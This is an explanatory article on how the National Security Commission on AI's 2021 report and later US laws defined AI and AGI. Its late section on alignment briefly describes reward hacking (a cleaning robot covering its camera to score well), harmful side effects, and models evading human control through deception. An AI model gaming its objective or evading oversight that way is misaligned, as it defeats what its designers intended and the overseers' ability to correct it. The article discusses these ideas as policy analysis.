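# How the National Security Commission on AI's 2021 final report defined AI and AGI

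## The commission and the definition of AI that Congress gave it

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a temporary federal body that advised the US Congress and the President on AI and national security from 2018 to 2021. It had 15 members, including its chair, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and its vice chair, Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. The commission delivered its final report on 1 March 2021 and described AI in it as "a constellation of technologies". It gave a single paragraph to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, and treated AGI as a long-term research goal.

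Congress defined AI in the law that created the commission. The definition listed five kinds of AI system and set the scope of the commission's work.

### Origin and mandate

Congress created the commission with the *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019* (2018), which became law on 13 August 2018. The commission's mandate is in section 1051. A National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the yearly US defense law, and Congress has put much of its AI legislation into these acts. In the act's other section on AI, section 238, Congress told the Secretary of Defense to draw up a strategic plan for AI and coordinate the department's work on it. *New defense policy a reminder that US is not alone in AI* (2018), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, took the two sections as a sign that lawmakers had ethics, public-private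 partnerships and competition with China in mind.

The commission's task was to "consider the methods and means necessary to advance the development of" AI, machine learning and "associated technologies" for the country's security and defense needs. Congress was asking how to get more AI, and it left the question of whether to want more to one side. Risk does appear further down, in the list of subjects that the members had to study. NSCAI's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a set of slides and biographies that became public through a records request, gives the list in full:

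- US competitiveness in AI, including public-private partnerships and investment
- ways to keep a technological advantage in defense
- international cooperation and foreign investment
- basic and advanced research
- workforce and education
- the risks of military use, including the law of armed conflict and the danger of escalation
- ethics
- data standards and the sharing of training data
- the evolution of AI and "appropriate mechanisms for managing such technology"

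A tenth item let the members add anything else they thought relevant to the common defense. The list does not mention AGI, though the item on the evolution of AI comes closest to the subject.

### The members

Inside Defense, a trade news service, used congressional records to work out who had appointed each member. The Defense Department chose two members and the Commerce Department one. The chair and the senior minority-party member of each chamber's armed services, intelligence and commerce committees chose the other twelve, one each, so Republicans and Democrats had six picks apiece. Mac Thornberry, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, appointed Schmidt. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, appointed Work. Senator Mark Warner first named a fellow senator, Martin Heinrich, but replaced him when the Senate Ethics Committee advised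 that Heinrich could not serve.

Five of the 15 commissioners had made their careers at large technology companies. They were Schmidt; Andrew Moore, who had just taken over Google's cloud AI division; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft's research arm; Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon Web Services; and Safra Catz, the chief executive of Oracle. Jassy and Catz joined while their companies were fighting in court over a very large Pentagon cloud contract. Two more members, Chris Darby and Gilman Louie, had run In-Q-Tel, a CIA-backed venture fund.

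A third of the commission's seats went to people from firms that stood to gain from federal spending on AI, and the commission recommended a great deal of it. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work called the $40 billion they wanted for AI research "a modest down payment". These industry ties are fair to consider when reading the recommendations, but they matter less for the five-part definition, which Congress settled in August 2018, before any member was appointed.

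Several commissioners were also technical experts. Steve Chien led the AI group at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and Kenneth Ford had founded a research institute on human and machine cognition. Horvitz was a past president of the main American association of AI scientists, and Moore had been dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University. Jason Matheny, a former director of the intelligence agencies' advanced research office, had earlier worked at Oxford on existential risks, or threats to humanity's survival.

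### From the first report to the last

The commission's final report was originally due in October 2020, but work began only in March 2019 and the dates moved. NSCAI's *Preface* to the final report lists its earlier publications: a first report in July 2019, interim reports in November 2019 and October 2020, two quarterly memorandums, and several papers on the COVID-19 pandemic. The members wrote that they published as they went because the technology moved so fast that holding everything back for a final report "was not an option." Congress put some of their proposals into the NDAA for fiscal year 2021 before the final report came out.

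NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) appeared in January and differs in places from the final text, so a quotation from "the NSCAI report" may come from either version. According to the commission's press release (Datanami, *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress*, 2021), the members unanimously approved the final text on 1 March 2021 and sent it to Congress and the President the same day. The commission dissolved on 1 October 2021.

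The public could follow much of the commission's work. By its own count, the commission held five public plenary sessions totaling about 15 hours and posted more than 700 pages of draft material for comment. A lawsuit forced some of this openness. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, sued in September 2019 after the commission refused it records, and a federal court ruled in June 2020 that the commission had to open its meetings and papers to the public.

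The copy of the full report that accompanies The Black Vault's *Final Report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is 756 pages long. NSCAI's home page, *The Final Report*, divides the 16 chapters into two parts. Part I, "Defending America in the AI Era", covers threats, warfare, intelligence, government staffing and civil liberties. Part II, "Winning the Technology Competition", covers talent, research funding, patents, microchips and alliances. "Blueprints for Action" set out steps for particular agencies, and NSCAI's *Appendices and Blueprints* includes a technical glossary, draft legislation and a table of funding requests. The passages on what AI and AGI are take up a few pages before chapter 1. They are background to a document about readiness, whose message Schmidt and Work summarize as "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era."

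### Machine learning, narrow AI and AGI

Three terms recur in everything the commission wrote about AI.

Machine learning means building software by fitting a model to data instead of writing every rule by hand. To catch junk email with handwritten rules, a programmer would list suspicious words and patterns. With machine learning, the programmer collects many thousands of messages that people have labeled as junk or genuine, and a program adjusts its internal numbers until its guesses match the labels. Deep learning, which produced most of the progress of the 2010s, uses neural networks, which are layers of simple arithmetic units with adjustable connections. NSCAI's *Interim Report* (2019) describes a training loop in which the network produces outputs, the software calculates the errors and adjusts the network's parameters, and the cycle repeats hundreds of thousands of times until the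 performance is acceptable.

Narrow AI performs well on particular tasks but does not carry the skill over to other tasks. A program that beats every human at chess cannot read an X-ray, or even play draughts, unless someone builds or trains it to.

By contrast, the commission used the term AGI in 2019 for the goal of building systems able "to perform all of the same intellectual tasks as humans". It said that people were the only existing example of general intelligence and that experts disagreed widely about when AGI might arrive. The commission chose to concentrate on narrow systems for the near term.

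That choice reflects the state of AI in early 2021, when ChatGPT was still more than a year and a half away and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was less than a year old. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text, and GPT-3 could write whole passages on request. *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, the section on definitions that opens NSCAI's final report, cites the GPT-3 paper as evidence of systems whose writing was "almost indistinguishable from human prose", and remarks that few people would have predicted this five years earlier. Most of the AI it describes is more ordinary, such as route planning, film recommendations and customer service by phone.

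The commission acknowledged several weaknesses in the machine learning of the day. Systems could absorb and amplify biases in their training data, and their models had so many parameters that people struggled to interpret them. They also needed large amounts of labelled data, and those that had learned one narrow task failed to generalize to related ones. This description is historical and is not a guide to present systems. Even then, it did not quite fit GPT-3, which had learned from ordinary unlabelled text and, as *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reported, could pick up a new task from a handful of examples.

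### The five-part definition

In 2019 the commission wrote that there was "no consensus on a singular definition of AI" and that many definitions served different communities. It briefly defined AI as the ability of a computer system to solve problems and perform tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence. But for the official scope of its work, it used the list that Congress had supplied, which it printed in a footnote to the final report.

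Section 238(g) of the same act uses the same list to define AI for the Defense Department. Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, a 2026 analysis by Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, reproduces the statutory text. The commission's footnote matches that text except that it lacks a comma in the fourth clause and hyphenates "decision-making". The five clauses are as follows.

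1. **Systems that work unsupervised, or that learn.** The clause covers any artificial system that handles "varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight", and also any that improves with experience when it has data to learn from. Either half is enough. A robot vacuum cleaner finding its way around the furniture meets the first, and a junk-mail filter meets the second.

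2. **Systems that do what takes human-like ability.** Here the test is the task: perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication or physical action of a human-like sort. It makes no difference whether the system is software or hardware, or how it works inside. Dictation on a phone is an everyday case.

3. **Systems "designed to think or act like a human".** This clause turns on the designer's aim. A customer-service chatbot that holds a conversation fits easily. Congress gave two examples of its own, cognitive architectures (software models of how memory, attention and reasoning fit together in a mind) and neural networks. The second is an odd fit, because engineers build plenty of neural networks, such as those that forecast electricity demand, with no thought of imitating a person.

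4. **Techniques that "approximate a cognitive task".** The other clauses describe systems, whereas this one describes methods, with machine learning as the named example. The statistical method that a streaming service uses to guess which film a viewer will like would count, even before anyone builds it into a product.

5. **Systems "designed to act rationally".** Rational has a technical sense here: the system chooses actions that serve its goals, whether or not a human would choose the same ones. Congress mentioned robots and "intelligent software agents". An agent, in the plainest of the meanings that the Defense Department's site ai.mil gives, is a program acting on behalf of a person or organization. A self-driving car is the familiar example, since it perceives the road, plans a route and steers. Dalton traces the clause to the work of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose textbook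 has taught AI to generations of students.

In the body of the final report, the commission reduced the list to two groups: technologies that solve tasks requiring human-like abilities, and technologies that may learn and act autonomously. This summary is easier to read but omits the fourth clause, on techniques.

The statutory definition is broader than the summary suggests. Section 238(g) says the term AI "includes" the five items, so the list may not be exhaustive, and a system needs to meet only one of them. Dalton sees a practical advantage in this, because new techniques will almost always fall under at least one clause, and a department that plans decades ahead needs a definition that lasts. But he objects that the definition also covers ordinary automation. Congress never specified how much human oversight is "significant", or how closely a system must approximate a cognitive task,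 and a loose boundary tempts contractors and program offices to relabel conventional software as AI to win money. Jacobs and Keefe, both Air Force lawyers, make a similar point in *Attorney's Guide to AI* about a much shorter definition, "the ability to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence". It covers aircraft autopilots and missile guidance, some of it technology nearly a century old. An autopilot would probably also meet the first of the five clauses.

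Dalton also wonders whether large language models, which came to prominence after 2018, fit comfortably. GPT-3 easily fits the wording of three clauses, because it was a neural network, learned from data, and performed tasks that call for human-like communication. The list still works well for deciding what counts as AI, and Congress relied on it in the defense law for fiscal year 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*. But it doesn't distinguish AI systems by how capable they are, so it covers a junk-mail filter, GPT-3 and a hypothetical AGI alike. This wasn't a drawback for the commission, which needed to know what it was allowed to study.

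## AI as "a constellation of technologies", and the definitions later US law used

Congress had told the commission what counted as AI, but the members gave their own account in "Artificial Intelligence in Context", a short chapter after the introduction. They wrote that AI is "not a single piece of hardware or software" but "a constellation of technologies". The executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report* contrasts AI with a single breakthrough "like a bat-wing stealth bomber". A government can count its bombers and know what each one costs and which firms can build it, but it can't do the same for a loose family of techniques that includes speech recognition, computer vision and machine learning.

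NSCAI published almost the same passage in its January 2021 draft. The final report's executive summary includes a version of the commission's plainer 2019 definition. The summary also uses "constellation" for a group of technologies that includes AI, whereas the chapter uses it for AI itself. In the summary, AI "sits at the center of the constellation of emerging technologies", alongside microelectronics, biotechnology, quantum computing and 5G.

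### The stack, the waves and the "age of deployed AI"

The commission listed six things that a working AI system needs and arranged them as a "stack":

- talent, meaning the people who create and manage everything else
- data, which for much of the machine learning of the day meant examples that people had labeled
- hardware, including cloud computing, storage and the networks that connect sensors to them
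- algorithms, the mathematical operations that get answers out of the data
- applications, which make the answers useful for a particular task
- integration, the work of fitting all of this into existing equipment, data flows and decisions

For a junk-mail filter in a government department, this means engineers, a large set of labeled messages, servers, a learning method and a junk folder that staff can check. Integration means getting the filter to work with a mail system that may be 20 years old. The commission called integration "daunting" and thought people had usually underestimated it, but ranked talent first, as "the most essential requirement".

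The stack began as a checklist for engineers and later became a policy framework. Andrew Moore, one of the commissioners, published a paper with several colleagues, *The AI Stack*, in May 2018, before Congress created the commission. The final version of the chapter cites that paper and a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, while the January draft cited only the Lincoln report.

The commission described the history of the field using a scheme from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the Pentagon. In the "first wave", researchers wrote knowledge into the machine by hand, as logic, plans or rules. In the "second wave", which the commission dated to the previous ten years, engineers trained statistical models on examples or simulations. The commission noted that most large systems in use combined the two. A bank's fraud detector, for instance,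 may combine a learned risk score with a handwritten rule that blocks any payment to a listed account.

The chapter then says that "the age of deployed AI" has arrived. Plentiful data, deep neural networks that had matured as problem solvers, and cheap access to powerful computers had come together, and AI was already in phones, wireless routers and cars. The commission quoted a 2019 article by Moore, which said the question was "no longer how this technology works" but what it could do for its users. That claim is hard to reconcile with the chapter's own footnote on models too opaque to interpret. It is more persuasive as a remark about adoption. In the January draft, the members described putting AI to use as "a slog even after the science is settled", and they expected many of the largest effects to come from methods that already existed, some over a decade old.

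The commission's forecast for the next decade of research emphasized human-machine teamwork, smaller and more efficient chips, explainable systems, and hybrids of hand-coded knowledge and statistical learning. The commission also hoped new training methods would reduce the need for vast data sets. It did not single out much larger models trained with much more computing power, which brought much of the progress of the next few years.

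### Edison and electricity

The report is inconsistent about whether AI resembles electricity. The executive summary says AI "is not even comparable to a general-purpose technology like electricity", meaning a technology that spreads through the whole economy and changes how other industries work. In the next sentence, the commission applies to AI Thomas Edison's prediction that electricity would "reorganize the life of the world".

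The members develop the comparison with electricity in the introduction. They recall that Edison made his prediction in 1901, two decades after the light bulb, and see the country "at a similar juncture", though they call AI "a very different kind of general purpose technology". The passage appears almost word for word in the January draft, where a footnote credits the comparison to Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher who had called AI the new electricity.

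The introduction's version fits the rest of the report better. The commission recommended training people, building shared infrastructure and pushing for adoption across the economy, which is what a country would do if it expected a general-purpose technology. The phrase "not even comparable" is probably just emphasis.

### Three systems that all count as AI

A hand-written expert system is a hard case for a definition of AI because it learns nothing. For example, a medical program might recommend antibiotics by working through several hundred if-then rules that doctors supplied and that change only when someone edits them. It meets the second clause of the five-part definition because choosing a treatment takes human-like reasoning. It also belongs to the first of the two groups in the commission's shortened version, and the commission names expert systems among the products of DARPA's first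 wave, so even a program from the 1970s can count as AI.

A spam filter counts as AI under the statute because it learns from data. The commission's shortened version is slightly stricter, since it describes technologies that "may learn and act autonomously", whereas Congress required either learning or unsupervised work. The filter meets the commission's version too, because it moves messages without human approval. GPT-3 easily qualifies, as it fits three of the statute's five clauses.

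Replacing GPT-3 with a model a hundred times more capable would not change the result of the test, because neither the statute nor the commission's chapter contains a capability threshold. Such a threshold is a stated level of ability at which a rule or duty begins to apply, and neither text sets a minimum score, range of tasks, model size or degree of danger. The executive summary notes that computers "in some instances exceed human performance", but this describes progress and does not set a threshold.

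There is a good case for such breadth, because a definition that began with the most advanced models would have missed cheap and widely available AI, which worried the commission at least as much as the research frontier did. In the draft, the members pointed out that many military uses would need only modest resources and "good, but not great, expertise". Anyone could download software for making deepfakes, and in the autumn of 2020 Azerbaijan had used Turkish drones and Israeli loitering munitions against Armenia.

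The broad definition also suited the commission's recommendations, many of which correspond to a layer of the stack. For talent, the commission wanted a digital service academy and easier immigration for skilled workers. For hardware, it wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in microelectronics. It also proposed a national research infrastructure to share computing power and data, and wanted the armed forces to be ready to use AI widely by 2025. Someone who thinks of AI as one product is likely to fund that product and overlook the people and infrastructure it depends on.

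The argument against such a wide definition is that it cannot single out the most capable models. An official who wants developers to test those models before release needs a narrower term, since this one also covers the antibiotic program. The word "constellation" has a related weakness because it suggests many separate technologies, each with its own job. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (October 2024) instead described "increasingly general-purpose" systems and said that a shared, multi-purpose capability might take over work that agencies had given to many individual tools.

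On balance, the broad definition was right for a commission that was mainly drawing up a list of things to buy, build and teach, though it would have been a poor basis for regulation. A law can serve both aims by defining AI broadly and then creating a narrower category for the strongest models, as several later texts do.

### The definition that Congress passed two months earlier

US law has a second main definition of AI, which Congress enacted before the final report, on 1 January 2021, as part of the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024) defines AI as "a machine-based system" that can, for human-defined objectives, make predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments". It adds that the system perceives its environment, abstracts what it perceives into models "through analysis in an automated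 manner", and uses those models to work out options for information or action.

The spam filter clearly fits this definition, since it takes in a message, compares it with a model built from earlier messages and chooses between the inbox and the junk folder. GPT-3 fits too, if reading text counts as perceiving a virtual environment. A lawyer could argue either way about the expert system, because it makes recommendations but people wrote its model of the problem, with no automated analysis. Like the 2018 list, this definition does not distinguish systems by capability.

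The definition was already law when the final report came out, so the report cannot have led to it. The definition's wording closely follows one that the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, adopted in 2019. The House had also put the National AI Initiative Act into its version of that year's defense bill before Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2020) presented *Joint Written Testimony* to a House subcommittee on 17 September.

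The commission did influence other parts of the same defense law. In their testimony, Schmidt and colleagues welcomed a House provision for a task force to plan a national AI research resource, which would give universities the computing power and data that large companies already had. The act that contained the definition also created the task force.

### Which definition the later texts use

Congress reused its 2018 list in the *Advancing American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), which set rules for AI in federal agencies and became law as part of the defense act for fiscal year 2023. But for that act's purposes, an "artificial intelligence system" excludes common commercial products with AI inside them, such as word processors and map navigation. The commission had used navigating traffic as an example of how ordinary AI had become. Congress excluded such products because they were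 ordinary, regardless of how capable they were.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, used the 2020 definition of AI as a machine-based system and added a second term, "dual-use foundation model". Such a model had to be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and be usable in many contexts. It also had to perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards against misuse.

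This definition separates the three systems. The expert system and the spam filter clearly don't meet it. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and a wide range of uses, is large and general enough, but probably doesn't meet the requirement for dangerous performance. The October 2024 memorandum, which carried out one of the order's instructions, adopted the order's definitions and added the term "frontier AI model" for general-purpose models near the cutting edge.

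The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs how federal agencies manage their work, kept the 2018 list in memorandum M-24-10, from March 2024, and in M-25-21, which replaced the earlier memo in April 2025. In both, OMB told agencies not to count systems whose behavior comes only from human-defined rules, though it warned them against treating any system as too simple to qualify. The antibiotic program is therefore AI under the statute's plain wording but not under OMB's guidance.

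According to GAO, Congress's audit office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, and new OMB memoranda followed. Three days after the revocation, Trump used the same 2020 definition of AI in his own AI order, which the U.S. Code reprints. He used it again in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which replaced Biden's 2024 memorandum in June 2026. There he also asked officials to keep their rules for national security systems as consistent as is appropriate with M-25-21, even though M-25-21 relies on the other definition.

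Trump's other main AI text of that month, Executive Order 14409, does not define AI. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyber operations and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models reach that level. Developers may then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The threshold is based on capability, but the public cannot see where it is set. Computing power is easier to check, and Hecht, Barron and Teo (2026), in *AI*, a law-firm briefing, note that the frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois use that measure.

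Congress still uses both definitions. An amendment that reached the House Rules Committee in June 2026 uses the 2018 list, while a 2026 Senate bill on voluntary AI standards uses the 2020 wording. In 2024, the Senate Homeland Security Committee worked on a bill that joined the two. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* would change the 2020 definition to also cover the abbreviation "AI". The committee approved the bill 29–0 in June 2026.

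The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed that month, distinguishes AI in general from its most advanced forms. It defines "artificial intelligence", "foundation model" and "frontier model" separately, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office.

### How much of this goes back to the commission

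The five-part definition that appears in later laws came from Congress, not the commission. OMB's memoranda, the House amendment of June 2026 and the commission's final report all trace back to that source, so the shared list is not evidence that anyone drafting the memoranda or the amendment had read the report.

Citations are better evidence of the commission's influence. In the Advancing American AI Act, Congress told OMB's director to consider the commission's recommended practices when writing guidance for agencies. The act cites the April 2021 update of "Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of AI", a separate paper on how agencies should build and use AI responsibly, which the commission first published in July 2020. The commission clearly influenced this law through its advice on practice, but for the definition of AI, the act refers to the 2018 statute.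 A Senate bill from the 2023–24 Congress also names the commission, in findings about the risks of AI.

The commission's own phrases have been less widely adopted. "Constellation of technologies" appears in neither the Advancing American AI Act nor the two presidential texts of June 2026, and it seems to be rare in official language generally. Drafters of laws may have had little use for it, because an agency cannot use a metaphor to determine whether a law covers a particular program.

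The term "stack" has fared better, but that owes little to the commission, since engineers were using it before the commission existed. The White House's 2026 memorandum defines an "AI technology stack" of hardware and infrastructure, data pipelines, models, security measures and applications, in wording that closely follows a July 2025 executive order on AI exports. This definition adds security to the commission's list and leaves out integration and talent, the layer the commission had put first. A separate section of the memorandum covers people, ordering faster hiring and a reserve of outside AI experts for the government to call on. The commission had asked for a civilian digital reserve corps in 2021, but the memorandum does not mention it.

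## What the report said about artificial general intelligence

The commission discussed AGI in the chapter "Artificial Intelligence in Context", under the heading "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence", the last of the chapter's research frontiers. The passage is one paragraph long in the January 2021 draft, and NSCAI's web edition of the final report has the same heading and opening sentence. The draft uses the term AGI once and otherwise refers to "more general AI".

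### What the paragraph says

The report first said that AI had so far shown "narrow and deep competencies" that differed fundamentally from human ones. It then named three things that people do and AI did not.

- People learn "without explicit supervised signals". Nobody has to show a child thousands of labeled pictures before the child can recognize a cat.
- People carry skills from one task to another, as a car driver does on first getting into a van.
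- People build up a large stock of commonsense knowledge and reason with it.

The draft's passage on reasoning says the third ability involves making presumptions about how objects behave and what other people intend, and using them to work out an action's likely results. For example, someone who sees a glass at the edge of a table moves it without having studied how glasses fall.

The commission attributed the term AGI to "some researchers", who used it for the goal of "extending AI beyond narrow, vertical wedges of expertise". This goal is much less demanding than the one in the 2019 interim report, which was to perform all the intellectual tasks that humans can, and it can be met by degrees. A program that did five unrelated jobs passably would be well on the way to the 2021 goal but still far short of the 2019 one. The commission did not say how to tell whether AGI had been achieved.

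The report described two views of how AI might become general. Some people expected specific breakthroughs to lead to human-like abilities, while others expected researchers to keep making AI more general along one or more dimensions of skill. The commission did not choose between these views, but thought both paths would require significant progress across the research areas in the chapter. It is hard to accept that progress in all of those areas is necessary. For example, chips small enough to run AI on a phone are useful, but it isn't clear why a general intelligence would need them.

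The paragraph ends by saying that more general AI, if anyone achieved it, would have "an enormous impact economically, socially, and in terms of security". The draft forecast that "breakthroughs are decades away and in no way guaranteed", but the members still wrote that the United States "should not shy away from studying, analyzing, and working to achieve" systems with more human-like abilities. This is mildly worded advice to help build AGI, and the draft attaches no safety condition to it. By January 2025, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that Schmidt founded after the commission closed, was urging "moonshot" AGI programs in its *AGI Memo* (2025).

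### Where "decades away" came from

The draft gives no source for the forecast. The paragraph's only footnote supports the remark that "some efforts" to pursue more general AI existed, and it cites two popular articles. One, on the website Towards Data Science, listed the top four companies in the race to AGI, and the other, in Analytics India Magazine, listed nine companies "doing exceptional work". This is thin support for a subject with such large stakes, especially since many of the chapter's other footnotes cite research papers. The forecast may have been the commissioners' own judgment, which several of them were well qualified to give.

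The report's view was close to the middle of expert opinion. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answer was a 50% chance within 45 years, or by about 2061.

But respondents to the same survey gave a 10% chance that machines would outdo people at every task within nine years, or by about 2025. The commission's wording, "in no way guaranteed," allows for AGI arriving late or never, but not early. Defense planners routinely prepare for events they consider unlikely, and would normally prepare for one with a 10% chance of happening within a decade.

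In September 2020, three groups that work on AI risk gave the commission a more open-ended forecast in response to its call for public comment. In *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020), the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence wrote of AGI's "possible advent" in "coming years or decades". They thought it deserved particular attention because of its "tremendous risk and uncertainty". They wanted the intelligence agencies to give emerging technologies, including AGI, more weight in their long-range forecasts, but warned against trusting any forecast too much. They also noted that further innovation might remove the need for large sets of labeled data.

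### GPT-3 in the same chapter

The commission listed learning without supervised signals among the things that set humans apart, although OpenAI had already gone a long way toward removing the need for those signals. A few pages earlier, the report had cited OpenAI's GPT-3 paper as evidence of how quickly language systems had improved.

GPT-3 trained by predicting text, so nobody had to label its training data. In a University of Rochester explainer, the computer scientist Christopher Kanan contrasts this kind of training with that of earlier narrow systems, which learned from data that people had annotated. The training software still computes an error at every step, but it gets the right answer from the text itself.

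GPT-3 also had some of the second ability, since it could pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. OpenAI's researchers reported that, given such examples, it added two-digit numbers almost perfectly and three-digit numbers correctly about 80% of the time, without being trained specifically to do arithmetic. It could also translate and answer trivia questions. GPT-3 kept nothing from one prompt to the next, so this ability fell well short of how people retain and reuse skills, but it was still hard to reconcile with the "narrow, vertical wedges" in the AGI paragraph. The draft's own table of current applications lists answering questions, writing text and generating computer code from verbal descriptions as things language systems could already do.

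The commission's view on common sense was better supported. GPT-3's developers wrote that the model had particular trouble with everyday physics, such as whether cheese melts in a fridge.

By January 2021, AI systems largely had one of the three missing abilities, partly had another, and were still weak at the third. The commission understandably missed some of this, because the GPT-3 paper was only eight months old and many experts doubted that larger language models would lead to anything general. On reasoning, the commission drew on sources that favored other approaches, including a company that had spent decades compiling a database of commonsense facts, and Gary Marcus's *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), which argued for combining neural networks with hand-built symbols. The members expected advances in "generalized structured ontologies", or organized catalogs of concepts, to help machines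 understand context.

Stanford's AI100 report of September 2021, part of a long-running study of the field, gives a useful comparison because its panel was looking at much the same evidence. The panel agreed that machine learning was "still far from producing fully general AI systems". But it said important progress toward generality had come "in the last few years", and it named three abilities that were improving:

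- learning in a self-supervised or self-motivated way
- learning continually, so that one system can solve problems in many fields without extensive retraining for each
- adapting what a system has learned on one task to new situations, with little or no extra training

The first and third closely match two of the abilities the commission said machines lacked. The commission described them as differences between people and machines, but eight months after the draft, the Stanford panel described them as areas of current progress. A policymaker who read only the commission's paragraph would have learned that AGI was distant, but not that researchers were already making progress on some of the missing abilities.

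### Alignment and loss of control

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. Researchers who worry about AGI consider alignment the central problem, because people may be unable to correct a very capable system that has the wrong goals. The January paragraph does not mention alignment, but the commission covered parts of it elsewhere.

The report's fullest treatment of AGI is in a paper on responsible AI, included in abridged form as an appendix. Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021) published a standalone version that August, titled *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*. Its first section is about aligning systems with American values and the rule of law, and much of it concerns privacy, fairness and the laws of war. The section then discusses objective functions, which are formulas that score outcomes. Many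 AI systems work by maximizing such a function, and its weights express what the designers value. For a self-driving car, giving more weight to speed may mean giving less to safety. Horvitz and colleagues wanted agencies to write these choices down, review them and set hard limits on outcomes that a system must never produce.

They also listed ways machine learning can fail by accident. One is reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. For example, a cleaning robot that earns points whenever its camera sees no dirt could cover the camera. Another is side effects, such as the same robot knocking over a vase because its objective doesn't account for vases. AI safety researchers had been studying both problems for years, partly because they expected the problems to become more dangerous as systems became more capable.

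The report's advice assumes that officials can inspect a system's objectives, choose its weights and check its behavior. That assumption is reasonable for a medical recommendation system or a tool for scheduling aircraft maintenance, but less helpful for a model whose goals emerge from training and cannot be read from its weights.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence had described the problem more directly in their comment. They named "misalignment between AI objective functions and human goals" as a possible cause of failures in power grids and nuclear command systems. They recommended "extreme care" in bringing AI into such systems and more federal money for safety research.

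Page 36 of the final report acknowledges that AGI could be dangerous and specifically calls for research on value alignment, according to a comment by Jon Rodriguez in Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety work. The paragraph in the January draft does neither, so the commission probably strengthened the passage before approving the final text. "Decades away" is therefore best quoted as the draft's wording, not as the commission's final position.

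The final report also discusses loss of control in war. Rodriguez noted that the commission wanted talks with China and Russia so that military systems acting at machine speed would not escalate a conflict further than any human intended. The commission also stated that the United States does not let AI authorize the launch of nuclear weapons. The worry here is that events could move too fast for commanders, which is a different problem from an AI system that resists correction and could happen with quite simple software.

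### How people received it in 2021

AGI was a small part of the report's early reception. Shah said he had not read the report because of its length, and he passed on other people's summaries. The highlights from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research group, covered military readiness, microchips, immigration, research budgets and export controls, but did not mention AGI. Jeff Ding, who writes a newsletter on AI in China, thought the opening was bluster for a Washington audience but found sensible ideas later in the report, particularly in the chapter on establishing justified confidence in AI systems.

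Rodriguez was more enthusiastic. To his knowledge, this was one of the first times that a leading government had called for value alignment. That overstates the commission's standing, since it was a temporary advisory body whose recommendations were not binding. But it advised Congress and the President, and documents at that level had rarely mentioned alignment.

The report's call for alignment research is a real step, but it appears on only one page of a long document that is mostly about moving faster.

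The commission also presented AI largely as a race. In the draft, the members warned that China could become "the world's AI superpower" within a decade, and argued that delay would leave the next generation with outdated tools against a modern adversary. They urged some caution, quoting the basketball coach John Wooden's advice to "be quick, but don't hurry". They also wanted AI rigorously tested before agencies used it, arguing mainly that operators and the public would reject machines they could not trust. The three risk groups worried instead that competition itself could push governments into "reckless innovation".

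The commission's mandate only partly excuses its brief treatment of AGI. Congress had asked it how to "advance the development" of AI for national security, so it was likely to write mostly about adoption and competition. But the mandate also covered how AI might evolve and how to manage it, a clause the three groups had cited in their comment, so the commission could have said more about AGI.

### The forecast against the AI of 2026

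The three abilities have held up poorly as a list of what AI lacks.

Language models now normally begin their training by learning without labels. Developers then train them further with explicit signals, which come from people's ratings of their answers and from tasks that software can grade automatically. The models also learn far less efficiently than people. According to Kanan, they typically train on trillions of words, while a child hears roughly a hundred million by the early teens.

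Mathematics gives a clear example of skills carrying over between tasks. In July 2024, Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top secondary-school students, with systems built specially for mathematics. A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reached gold-medal standard with versions of general-purpose language models, which solved five of the six problems in ordinary language. By late 2026, the leading models were working on unsolved research problems. The same models also write software and answer questions about law and medicine, so the phrase "narrow, vertical wedges" no longer describes them.

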